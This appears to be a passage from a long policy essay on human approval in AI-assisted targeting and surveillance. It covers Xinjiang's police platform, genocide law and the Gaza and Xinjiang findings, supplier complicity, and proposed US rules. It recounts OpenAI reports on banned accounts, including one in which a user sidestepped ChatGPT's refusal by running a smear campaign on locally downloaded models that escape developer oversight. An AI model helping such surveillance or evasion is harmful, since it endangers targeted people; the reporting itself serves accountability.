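| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

"Education and training" meant indoctrination camps, which outside observers believe came to hold more than a million people. Excluding those whom officers could not yet detain, about 87% of the people flagged were in a camp or a cell within the week. Officers cleared at most the 419 people in the last row, and the bulletin does not show that they cleared any of them.

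Such a high rate could mean that officers approved the flags without looking, or they might have checked every case properly and found that the person had used someone else's phone. When the state treats ordinary behaviour as grounds for suspicion, a flag can be accurate even though the person is harmless. The bulletin does not show whether officers more often checked the flags or simply approved them, and the difference would have mattered little to most of the people detained.

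Officers did find mistakes in the list. Some people had moved away, others did not match their identity documents, and some were dead while somebody else used their papers. The bulletin called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officers to trace them, whereas in a targeting system such discoveries should take a name off the list. Public officials got better treatment and, if checks found no problem, could settle the matter with their employer and sign a guarantee.

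Other bulletins show how little evidence the police needed. One concerned people from Xinjiang who had obtained documents from Chinese embassies abroad. If "suspected terrorism cannot be ruled out", officers were to arrest those still outside the country as soon as they crossed the border. Investigators can rarely rule out a suspicion, so this standard makes it very difficult to clear anyone. Another bulletin counted 1,869,100 Uyghur users of a file-sharing app called Zapya, of whom 32, or about one in 58,000, had reportedly joined terrorist organisations.

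### China's justification

According to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019), the Chinese embassy in London said that thousands of terrorist incidents had struck Xinjiang between the 1990s and 2016, and that the government had set up "vocational education and training centres" to prevent more. The embassy denied that detention camps existed and called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Experts consulted by the ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published the leak, disagreed. One specialist in classified Chinese documents found that the leaked ones matched every official template he had seen.

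The platform's reach is hard to explain as a search for terrorists. Xinjiang has suffered violence, notably the bombing of a market in Urumqi in 2014, and any government would have looked for the people responsible. But in 2019 the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists across the region since 2014, and officials in just four prefectures sent more people than that to camps in a single week. Human Rights Watch also found that many, if not most, of the behaviours the platform flags have no clear connection with terrorism.

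Human Rights Watch believes that many, perhaps all, of these surveillance practices also violate Chinese law. If so, a rule limiting the police to lawful uses would in theory have stopped these practices. But China has no independent courts to enforce such a rule.

### When officials hold back

There is little public evidence on how often Chinese censors or police deliberately spare someone. The best sign that some do is the June 2017 bulletin, which criticized local officials for ignoring the verification work, handling cases in a "mediocre" way and acting out of fear. It also described university students and public employees as "difficult to handle". Some officials were apparently reluctant to lock up people they knew or people with influential friends. Their superiors responded by telling local leaders to supervise the results personally.

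Local officials also appear to have had some discretion. Hotan prefecture accounted for 542 of the 706 criminal detentions, while Kashgar, where far more people were flagged, recorded none. But Kashgar sent 11,165 people to camps, so this discretion may have affected where people were locked up more than whether they were locked up.

Censors have strong reasons to be strict, because leaving up a forbidden post can get a reviewer sacked and a platform suspended, but neither is often punished for deleting a harmless one. Leaking documents may have been the most valuable resistance by people inside the system. Without these leaks, outsiders would know far less about Douyin's manuals or how many people were sent to camps.

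Full automation would remove these people, who can tire, feel sorry for a neighbour or send a manual to a journalist. It would also cost less. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on internal security in 2019, more than its official military budget. Law hopes that creative protesters will overwhelm the censors during a political crisis if the state cannot afford enough reviewers. Cheaper and better software makes this less likely.

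A fully automatic system might be slow to recognise a new form of protest. When people held up blank sheets of paper to oppose China's COVID-19 restrictions, there were no words to detect. Liu Lipeng, a former censor at the social network Weibo, told the ABC that "human creativity can still crush AI censors many times over". Ryan and colleagues expect future advances to reduce the need for human reviewers. The job advertisements they cite date from 2025, so companies may already need fewer reviewers.

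Automation is also spreading to languages that commercial developers have neglected. Chinese models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because these languages have few speakers and offer little profit, so companies have advertised for human reviewers who can read them. A state-funded laboratory founded in Beijing in 2023 is now developing language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Its research on monitoring online opinion is meant to produce a "public-opinion prevention and control platform".

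### What AI suppliers have seen

OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China, but some people there use ChatGPT through software that disguises their location. Because OpenAI runs the service on its own computers, it can examine what suspicious users type, which Anthropic could not do with the military's copy of Claude. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on accounts it banned.

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users who used ChatGPT to edit sales pitches and code for a tool to monitor foreign social media. The tool was supposed to find calls to join protests about human rights in China and pass them to the Chinese authorities. The users did not run it on ChatGPT, and their code mostly relied on Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download.

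OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected with a government body, who wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare travel bookings with police records to give early warning of a person's movements. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users whose vocabulary suggested police work and who asked for a plan to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on how to collect it.

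A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how little a refusal may achieve. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The campaign wasn't very successful, since none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views.

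The same user described about 300 people doing this kind of work in one province, with Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on local computers. The user also mentioned that a young woman was arrested and interrogated because she was suspected of posting a tweet supporting Taiwan. Once a police force has downloaded a model, the developer cannot see the requests or ban the user.

OpenAI could not verify most of these claims, and people writing progress reports often exaggerate. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in such stories, because it promotes its products as "democratic AI" in contrast to Chinese ones. But its investigators found some of the campaign's hashtags and fake accounts online, which makes the Takaichi case more credible than the rest.

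### Political speech in a democracy

Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that predictive policing and automated moderation have harmed people in democracies as well as in China, but they blame the harm in democracies mostly on neglect and consider the harm in China deliberate. This distinction is broadly fair, but elected governments sometimes want to punish critics too.

Suppose an American agency used a model to search foreign students' posts for political opinions the agency disliked, and an official confirmed each match before the student lost their visa. The official could prevent some mistakes by checking that the student had written the post, but this would not protect a student who had. A ban like the one in OpenAI's Pentagon contract might not help either, because it protects "U.S. persons and nationals", and American surveillance law generally counts only citizens and permanent residents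 as U.S. persons.

The student's best protection would be a judge who could strike down the rule itself. American judges sometimes rule against the government in speech cases. Judge Lin did so in Anthropic's case in California, although the company lost the parallel case in Washington. Anthropic could afford to litigate in both courts, but a student facing deportation might have to leave the country before any judge ruled.

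## Genocide: when the approvers intend the harm

Human approval protected few of the people Xinjiang's police software flagged, because the government wanted to lock them up. It would protect even fewer members of a group that a government wanted to destroy.

### What the Genocide Convention forbids

The Genocide Convention of 1948 covers five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. Any of these is genocide if the perpetrator aims to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, "in whole or in part", as such, an aim lawyers call specific intent. The law sets no minimum number of deaths. An army that kills 10,000 civilians to capture a port may have committed war crimes and crimes against humanity,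 but it has not committed genocide unless it also aimed to destroy the group they belonged to.

Perpetrators seldom announce that they intend to destroy a group, so courts usually infer this intent from what they did. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, accepts a pattern of conduct as proof only if this intent is the only reasonable explanation for it. The UN Commission of Inquiry's *Legal analysis of the conduct of Israel in Gaza* (2025) explains that other motives, such as gaining land or a military advantage, don't rule out this intent.

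States must also prevent genocide. The duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, and the state must then use whatever means it reasonably has. In 2007 the ICJ ruled that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, where they killed more than 7,000 men and boys in July 1995. The court did not find Serbia responsible for committing the genocide or for complicity in it, but ruled that Serbia had broken the duty to prevent it because it had influence over those forces and failed to use it.

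### Mistaken, permitted and intended harm

An approver's power to prevent harm depends on what the people in charge want. At Minab nobody is known to have wanted to hit a school, so an officer who recognised the building could have expected superiors to cancel the strike. An Israeli officer who objected to killing 15 civilians along with one junior militant had less reason to expect that if orders allowed such strikes, as Abraham's sources say. When the approvers want the victims dead, requiring their approval does not limit the killing, and more careful checking of the list lets fewer people escape.

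If a bomb kills a family in Gaza, software may have misidentified the father, the rules may have allowed a strike on him that would also kill his family, or a commander may have wanted the whole family dead. The rubble looks the same in each case, and much of the argument over genocide in Gaza is about which explanation fits most of the killing.

People in the same chain of command can also have different intentions. A leader may want to destroy a group while the officer approving strikes believes that each target is a militant. The officer would struggle to recognize the leader's intent, because judges infer genocide from the scale of the killing, its repetition and the overall situation, while a target file describes one man and one house. Some methods of genocide don't involve target files. A cabinet can starve a population by closing a border, and this fully meets a requirement that a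 person make the final decision.

### People who refused

The best argument for keeping people involved even so is that they sometimes refuse. Software does so only if someone has trained it to.

In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning examined the well-documented case of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of nearly 500 men, most of them middle-aged and from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Wilhelm Trapp, told them they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped out. Others dropped out or hid once the shooting began, and Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided killing. The rest shot about 1,500 people that day.

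The men who stepped out suffered no serious punishment. Browning adds that in decades of post-war trials, no defendant could document a case of a German being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Conditions for refusal in the battalion were therefore unusually good, but the killing still went ahead.

The battalion's commanders also changed their methods in response to the men's distress. In the next large massacre, at Łomazy in August, auxiliaries recruited in Soviet territory did most of the shooting. Later the policemen often cleared ghettos and forced people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, which spared them from killing most of the victims themselves. By the end, the battalion had taken part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and deporting 45,000.

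Historians disagree about why most of the men took part. Browning emphasises conformity, careerism and deference to authority, which would mean that even men who did not start out wanting the harm could seldom bring themselves to refuse. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same interrogation records for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), argues that they killed because they hated Jews, which would make many of them approvers who intended the harm.

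Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, had a much harder choice at Srebrenica. By his account, when he objected to shooting prisoners at a farm, his superiors told him he could line up with them. He shot about 70 people. Later that day he and some comrades refused to kill about 500 more men held in a nearby hall, and other soldiers killed them.

Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, had more success. On 16 March 1968 he saw American soldiers killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and had the group flown to safety. His radio reports also led a commander to order an end to the killing. By then the soldiers had murdered several hundred people.

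But Thompson was not an approver. He came from outside the unit doing the killing, with his own aircraft, guns and radio, and he could report to a superior who was willing to stop the killing. In a genocide ordered from the top, such a report goes to the people who gave the order.

### The arithmetic of refusal

A simple model shows why the number of people involved matters. Let each person refuse with a probability of 0.5%, independently of everyone else. The probability that all *n* people go along is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

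chance of at least one refusal = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

| People needed | Chance that at least one refuses | Average number of refusers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 200 | 63.3% | 1 |
| 2,000 | 99.996% | 10 |

If software lets 20 people do work that used to take 2,000, the chance that at least one person refuses falls from near certainty to about one in ten. A person may still approve every case, so the government can truthfully say that a human is in the loop.

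The model overstates the power of refusal, because refusers are usually easy to replace. Ten refusals among 2,000 people leave 1,990 to carry on. Even if 20% refused, the top of Browning's range, the other 1,600 could finish the work in 25% more time. One refusal matters much more if the refuser has a rare skill, warns the victims or gives documents to a journalist.

People also do not decide independently. In experiments in the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what seemed to be increasingly strong electric shocks. In one version, 26 of 40 continued to the highest level. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused, only 4 of 40 did. But when someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer did a supporting task, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. An analyst who confirms a name for somebody else to bomb is in much the same position as those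 volunteers. The exact rates are a poor guide to war, though, because some volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake.

If the 2,000 people belong to 20 units of 100, and each unit acts as one with the same 0.5% chance of refusing, the chance of any refusal drops to 9.5%. But each refusal then involves 100 people. Governments have more to fear from a rare mutiny than from regular refusals by individuals, whom they can reassign.

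Mutinies have helped to bring down governments. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), a study of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns, found that campaigns were more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. But that evidence is mostly about soldiers facing compatriots who want a new government or independence. In a genocide, the victims usually belong to a different ethnic or religious group from the soldiers, who are then less likely to identify with them. In Bahrain in 2011, largely Sunni forces stayed loyal and suppressed mainly Shia protesters.

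Even a senior officer who refuses an order can be replaced. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's elite formations, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed and imprisoned him, and the army entered the city anyway.

Needing many participants doesn't guarantee that a genocide will fail either. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. If 0.5% of a group that size refused, there would be about 1,000 refusers, yet the killers murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. But the organisers had to mobilise participants through radio broadcasts, local officials and threats, which gave outsiders some warning and a chance to interfere. A government that needs only 20 trusted analysts and some aircraft can prepare much less visibly. The number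 of people a government needs may therefore matter more than whether one of them must approve each death.

### The genocide findings on Gaza

On 16 September 2025 the UN Commission of Inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza and was still committing it. It found that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, all except the forcible transfer of children. The UN Human Rights Council set up the commission in 2021 to investigate all sides, and the commission had earlier found that Palestinian armed groups committed war crimes in the attack of 7 October 2023. The commission is not a court, and its findings are not legally binding.

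The commission treats statements by Israeli leaders as direct evidence of specific intent. Yoav Gallant, then defence minister, announced a complete siege on 9 October 2023 and said Israel was fighting "human animals". President Isaac Herzog said on 13 October that "an entire nation" was responsible for the attack. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the country to remember Amalek, a biblical enemy whose people God orders the Israelites to kill, including infants.

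Each of these statements can also be read more narrowly. Gallant used "human animals" to describe Hamas fighters the next day, Herzog later said that many Palestinians were innocent, and Netanyahu said in the same speech that the goal was to defeat "the murderous enemy". The commission considers Herzog's clarification an attempt to deflect responsibility. It also argues that soldiers understood the leaders' words as a call to destroy Palestinians in Gaza, citing troops who chanted about Amalek.

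The evidence from Israel's conduct varies in strength. The commission infers that Israel deliberately targeted civilians partly because more than half of the dead were women, children or old people. That proportion alone is weak evidence of intent, since an army that bombs militants at home and permits their families' deaths would produce a similar one. The siege is harder to explain as a by-product of attacks on Hamas. In January 2024 the ICJ ordered Israel to enable aid to reach Gaza, and in March 2024 it ordered Israel to ensure that aid did. Yet from 2 March to 19 May 2025, Israel let in no food, water, fuel or medicine. The commission also cites doctors who treated children shot in the head, and the shelling of Gaza's largest fertility clinic, which destroyed about 4,000 embryos. The commission found no credible sign that the clinic had been used for military purposes.

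Israel called the findings "libellous", according to Down To Earth's *Israel’s Gaza offensive amounts to genocide, UN commission probe finds*. Its deputy attorney general, Gilad Noam, says the war's aims were always to eliminate the military and governing power of Hamas and other groups and to bring the hostages home. JNS's *Israel rejects South Africa’s ‘blood libel’ genocide case* reports that Israel claims to have made "extraordinary efforts" to reduce civilian harm and accuses Hamas of using Gazans as human shields. South Africa correctly answers that self-defence cannot justify genocide, but a military aim still matters as evidence. If that aim reasonably explains the whole pattern of conduct, the ICJ cannot infer specific intent from the pattern.

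South Africa brought its case against Israel to the ICJ on 29 December 2023, and within a month the court ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocide. The court has not ruled that Israel committed genocide. As Daily Maverick's *Don’t hold your breath* (2026) recounts, the judges found it plausible that at least some of the rights South Africa wanted to protect were at risk, which is a much lower standard than finding that genocide occurred. The UN commission writes that the court put states on notice of "the plausibility of the State of Israel committing genocide", which goes further than the order's wording.

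Israel filed its written defence on 12 March 2026 and disputes the court's jurisdiction. South Africa's reply is due on 22 November 2027 and Israel's response on 22 May 2029, according to The Citizen's *ICJ sets new deadlines for SA-Israel genocide in Gaza case*. A judgment is therefore unlikely before late 2029. On 25 August 2026, South Africa gave the court a dossier accusing Israel of ignoring the court's three orders. DIRCO's *South Africa submits dossier to the ICJ on Israel’s non-compliance* (2026), a statement from the South African foreign ministry, reports that at least 73,407 Palestinians have been killed since October 2023.

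### AI in the case against Israel

The commission does not mention AI in its analysis of the killings, specific intent or Israel's responsibility. It attributes the deaths to heavy bombs in crowded districts, direct shootings, attacks on hospitals and the blocking of aid, and it holds the leaders in charge of the war strategy ultimately responsible. Better review of the names Lavender produced would not have prevented most of these deaths.

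Another UN body, the Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices, does discuss AI. In a statement published by the United Nations (2024), the committee, made up of Malaysia, Senegal and Sri Lanka, called Israel's warfare "consistent with the characteristics of genocide". It criticised AI-assisted targeting "with minimal human oversight", combined with heavy bombs, as a sign that Israel disregarded its duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. That accusation falls under the law of war. Careless review may show indifference to civilian deaths, but genocide requires an aim to destroy a group.

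Several experts interviewed in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* also emphasize the role of people. The technology journalist Brian Merchant argued that AI gives armies a rationale for violence they already wanted to commit. An officer can tell a colleague, or themselves, that a system selected the target. If Merchant is right, software may make approvers less likely to refuse, even when it doesn't change who dies, because they feel less responsible for the decision.

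### Competing judgments on Xinjiang

The American government declared on 19 January 2021 that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs, and the incoming Biden administration agreed. *Foreign Policy* reported a month later that State Department lawyers had found strong evidence of crimes against humanity but not enough to prove genocide.

The Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London chaired by the barrister Geoffrey Nice, reached a narrower finding of genocide in December 2021. It had no evidence of mass killing and based its finding entirely on measures to prevent births, such as sterilisations and compulsory contraceptive implants. Xinjiang's official birth rate fell from about 16 per 1,000 people in 2017 to about 8 in 2019. China attributes the fall to applying family-planning law equally to all ethnic groups, to later marriage and to the decline of religious extremism.

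In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity, but it did not accuse China of genocide. Much of the disagreement over genocide is about the word "destroy". A campaign to make Uyghurs abandon their religion and language could erase a culture, but the Convention covers only physical and biological destruction. So the Tribunal had to infer that China wanted fewer Uyghurs to exist, not just that it wanted to control or assimilate them.

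The police platform is more directly connected to the detentions than to the birth limits, but officials also used the camps to enforce those limits. Breaking them was the most common reason for detention in a leaked list from Karakax county. An officer who carefully confirmed how many children a woman had helped enforce the policy that the Tribunal judged genocidal.

No international court is likely to settle the question soon. China is a party to the Genocide Convention but rejected the clause that gives the International Court of Justice (ICJ) jurisdiction over disputes, and it has not joined the International Criminal Court. The United States also has a reservation to the ICJ clause.

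### Approval records as evidence of intent

Recorded approvals could help prosecutors even if they save nobody at the time. Nazi killing squads in the Soviet Union sent detailed tallies of their victims to Berlin. When their leaders were tried in Nuremberg in 1947, the prosecution presented its case in only two days, relying almost entirely on those reports.

A modern targeting system could keep a fuller record, which might show when commanders lowered a threshold, whether they already knew how many names were wrong, and what they did when an officer objected. A search that selected people by ethnicity, or an order to continue after reviewers had reported that the targets were civilians, would be strong evidence of specific intent.

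The same records could also protect the guilty. If each entry gives "Hamas operative" as the reason for a strike, defence lawyers can point to thousands of recorded military reasons, and the judges must decide whether specific intent is still the only reasonable explanation. An approval after 20 seconds produces the same entry as one after five hours, unless the system also records how long the officer took and what evidence they opened.

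Records written by the people under suspicion need to be checked against independent evidence. On 23 March 2025 Israeli soldiers killed 15 medics and other aid workers near Rafah. The army stated that vehicles had approached suspiciously without headlights or emergency signals. A video recovered from a dead medic's phone showed clearly marked ambulances with their lights on. The army acknowledged "professional errors" but maintained that the soldiers had felt threatened. If those soldiers had needed approval from headquarters, the approval log would probably have contained the same false description.

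Governments also control access to such records. Israel has not let the UN commission into Gaza, although the ICJ ordered it to admit UN investigators. The court also ordered Israel to preserve evidence, and Amnesty International (2026) accuses Israel of violating that order.

### When a supplier becomes complicit

A seller does not commit a crime merely by selling a product that a customer later uses in a genocide. International tribunals have generally required that the help had a substantial effect on the crime and that the helper knew this. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter and refers to help given "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. To be complicit in genocide, a supplier must at least know of the perpetrators' specific intent but need not share it.

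In 1946 a British military court sentenced two German businessmen, Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher, to death for supplying the pesticide Zyklon B to concentration camps, knowing that the SS used it to kill people. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold chemicals to Saddam Hussein's government, which made them into poison gas and used it against Iraqi Kurds. In 2005 a court in The Hague found that the attacks on the Kurds were genocide and convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes. But it acquitted him of complicity in genocide, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew the government intended to destroy the Kurds as a group.

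Prosecutors would face the same problem with an AI company. A firm that supplies a general language model may know that an army uses it for targeting without knowing what the army's leaders intend. Its legal risk grows if it adapts the product to pick out an ethnic group, or if it keeps providing updates and engineers after credible evidence of genocide has emerged. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told +972 Magazine in 2024 that technology companies working with Israel's military risked becoming liable for aiding and abetting. Prosecutors would have to prove what each company knew.

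Genocide is unlawful everywhere, so a contract clause that allows any lawful use forbids it. But a government committing genocide will deny it, and a supplier that cannot see how the government uses its model will find it hard to prove that the denial is false. Not knowing also makes the supplier harder to convict. A company worried mainly about its own liability therefore has a reason not to monitor how its model is used, unless the law also punishes deliberate ignorance.

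Victims now have less chance of bringing such cases in American courts. In 2011, followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued the technology company Cisco, accusing it of helping to build the "Golden Shield", a surveillance system that they say the police used to find and torture them. Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it doesn't customise products for repression, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs by six votes to three. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains that courts may no longer create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that foreigners had used for human rights claims. The justices also held that a separate law on torture does not cover aiding and abetting.

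The ruling did not decide whether Cisco had helped the Chinese police persecute anyone, and it does not change criminal law. But a government prosecutor would have to bring any criminal case, and the supplier may be selling to that same government. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the decision severely curbs lawsuits over American complicity in crimes as grave as genocide, according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Cisco Systems v. Doe*.

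States that supply weapons or other support can be complicit too. Navi Pillay, who chaired the UN commission, said that failing to act on clear signs of genocide amounts to complicity (UN News, 2025). Under the ICJ's narrower ruling on Srebrenica, a state that merely stands by may break its duty to prevent genocide, but it is complicit only if it gives help while knowing that genocide is under way or about to begin. Nicaragua has asked the ICJ to hold Germany responsible for "facilitating genocide" through its support for Israel. In September 2026 Germany asked the judges to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction (AFP, *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case*, 2026). If they agree, they will not rule on whether Germany's support was unlawful.

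## Safeguards beyond the approver

Prosecutors who accuse a supplier of complicity must prove what the supplier knew. They face a similar problem with officers who approve unlawful strikes, because most war crimes depend on what the attacker intended or knew. Requiring human approval means that a named person approves each strike, but that person may have a good defence, and punishing them would not change the threshold or the orders they worked under.

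### When nobody has to answer

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker means to hit them. An attack on a military target that also kills civilians is a crime only if the attacker knows the harm to them will be clearly excessive. An officer who approved the Minab strike in the honest belief that the school was a naval base would probably have committed neither crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, under which recklessness about hitting civilians could be enough. The UN mission's finding on Minab comes closest to that test.

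Better evidence of what commanders knew could change the legal position. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cited reports in July that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If they did, a prosecutor could argue that they recognised the risk and accepted it. The argument is much weaker if the only warning was the analyst's 2019 note, which was in a system not connected to the targeting database.

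Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are also criminally liable for crimes they did not order if they had effective control over the troops who committed them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This covers generals who avoid learning the details. But the doctrine only applies if a subordinate has committed a crime, and an officer who made an honest mistake in approving a strike may not have committed one. Prosecutors could instead charge the general with personally ordering a reckless campaign, but they would have to prove the general's own state of mind.

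An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had proper approval, and nobody was punished for it. Analysts followed an aid worker's Toyota for about eight hours and mistook the driver for an Islamic State bomber. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law. When software helps to choose the target, responsibility is spread even more widely. The approver can cite the target's high score, the developer can say that officers set the threshold score, and the commander can point to the approver's signature.

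Sometimes one person does take the blame, often whoever was closest to the machine. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

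In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and its own software did not identify the pedestrian correctly. Prosecutors brought no criminal case against Uber but charged the safety driver, who had looked away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly at fault, as a careless approver would be, but Uber had designed a job that required someone to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours and react within seconds.

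On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions, as Oliverio reported. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, including staff of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. None were from the Pentagon or its suppliers, so nobody had to defend the current procedures. The commission can hold hearings but cannot send bills to the full House.

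The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Adam Schiff of California, would require the Pentagon to name an accountable officer for each "engagement or class of engagements" with an AI-assisted weapon. This would have to be the highest-ranking officer in command of that weapon, however much the AI had contributed. The rule would make it harder to blame a junior approver. But one "class" could include thousands of strikes, and the bill does not change what prosecutors must prove, so a general named as accountable for a strike like Minab could still have a complete defence in court.

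### The inspector general's review

An army can learn from a mistake that no court would punish if someone is assigned to study it. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. To address approvers' errors, the plan called under one objective for training against cognitive bias and for "red teams" that look for other explanations of the evidence before a strike.

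The Pentagon's Inspector General (2026) reported on 13 May that the department had not fully achieved any of the 11 objectives by the plan's deadline at the end of September 2025. The programme already had problems before Hegseth took over. Its steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions, and many offices had trouble hiring qualified people. Still, more than half of the objectives were mostly complete by February 2025.

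That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed drastic cuts. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but officials had already begun to dismantle the programme. The committee stopped meeting, staff left or moved to other jobs, and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm that was due to open on 1 October 2025.

Federal law still requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run a centre for protecting civilians. The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying and recommended that it plan how to comply. The under secretary for policy saw no need for this, arguing that the centre still had full-time staff. An inspector general cannot force the department to act, so the dispute remained unresolved. Policy officials had also refused to let the auditors observe a committee meeting or use the system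 that tracked progress on the earlier plan.

A former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). A Just Security analysis notes doubts about the office's independence, because the administration had dismissed the previous inspector general and the successor had earlier ties to the administration. Even so, the report includes evidence that embarrasses the department. Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the auditors that the cuts increased the risk of civilian casualties, failed strikes and wasted munitions.

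### Stricter settings

Commanders can raise the software's threshold for flagging people, which can prevent many mistakes before any name reaches an approver. In the invented city of a million people, the software flagged 9,000 of the 10,000 fighters and 9,900 other residents. If a higher threshold flags 70% of the fighters and 0.1% of everyone else, the list shrinks from 18,900 names to 7,990, of which 990 are wrong, and precision rises from 48% to 88%. But the list then leaves out 3,000 fighters instead of 1,000.

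A lower limit on permitted civilian harm can spare the families of correctly identified fighters, as it apparently did for a time in Gaza. It also means fewer people die alongside a target chosen by mistake.

Commanders control both settings and can relax them in a moment. Israeli officers said this happened when targets ran short. An army could make such changes harder by requiring a senior officer to sign each one, explain it in writing and renew it every few days. These rules would not restrain leaders who want civilians dead, because the same leaders would choose the settings.

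Members of Congress have paid little attention to these numbers. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would let the defence secretary waive its ban on autonomous killing if, among other conditions, the system errs no more often than trained people. This condition limits the error rate but not the number of errors. At a 5% error rate, analysts who select 100 targets would cause five mistaken strikes, while software that selects 2,000 would cause 100.

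Schiff's bill, like Directive 3000.09, is meant to prevent "unintended engagements". The term covers civilian harm only if the harm exceeds what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so it leaves out harm that a commander has lawfully accepted in advance.

### A second source, enough time and freedom to refuse

In July 2026 three Democrats and a Republican introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the House. For five years, the bill would require anyone using an AI-enabled system for an attack to verify the target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This would stop officers from using one program's output to confirm another's. Such a rule might have caught some cases in Gaza in which a militant's phone had passed to somebody else.

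But the same rule would probably not have saved the school in Minab. People had written the database entry, and the satellite images were not AI-generated, so officers could have met the requirement with evidence seven years out of date. A better rule would require a recent source with a separate origin. The word "exclusively" leaves another gap, because an AI summary of an informant's report might qualify. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) says the bill raises the right question, but warns that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last".

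An approver also needs time to examine the second source. Just Security points out that the Senate bills leave open how much time, and Schiff's bill mentions time only as something that testing "may" cover. A command that can strike 1,000 sites in a day would need only a modest staff to review them carefully. Even if two people separately spent half an hour on each target, 100 officers could finish in about ten hours.

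Officers could evade a minimum review time by opening a file and doing something else until it ran out. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan worries that faster targeting will make human judgement procedural instead of reflective, and a compulsory wait could become another formality. The rule would work better if the army also recorded which evidence the officer opened and made sure the file contained useful information.

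Soldiers must already refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but most doubts about a target are less clear-cut. A useful right of refusal would let an approver decline a strike because the evidence is weak, without harming their career. Some refusals would be wrong and let a dangerous fighter escape. The army could limit this by sending the file to a second reviewer, as long as that reviewer sees the objection and commanders cannot keep asking new reviewers until one agrees.

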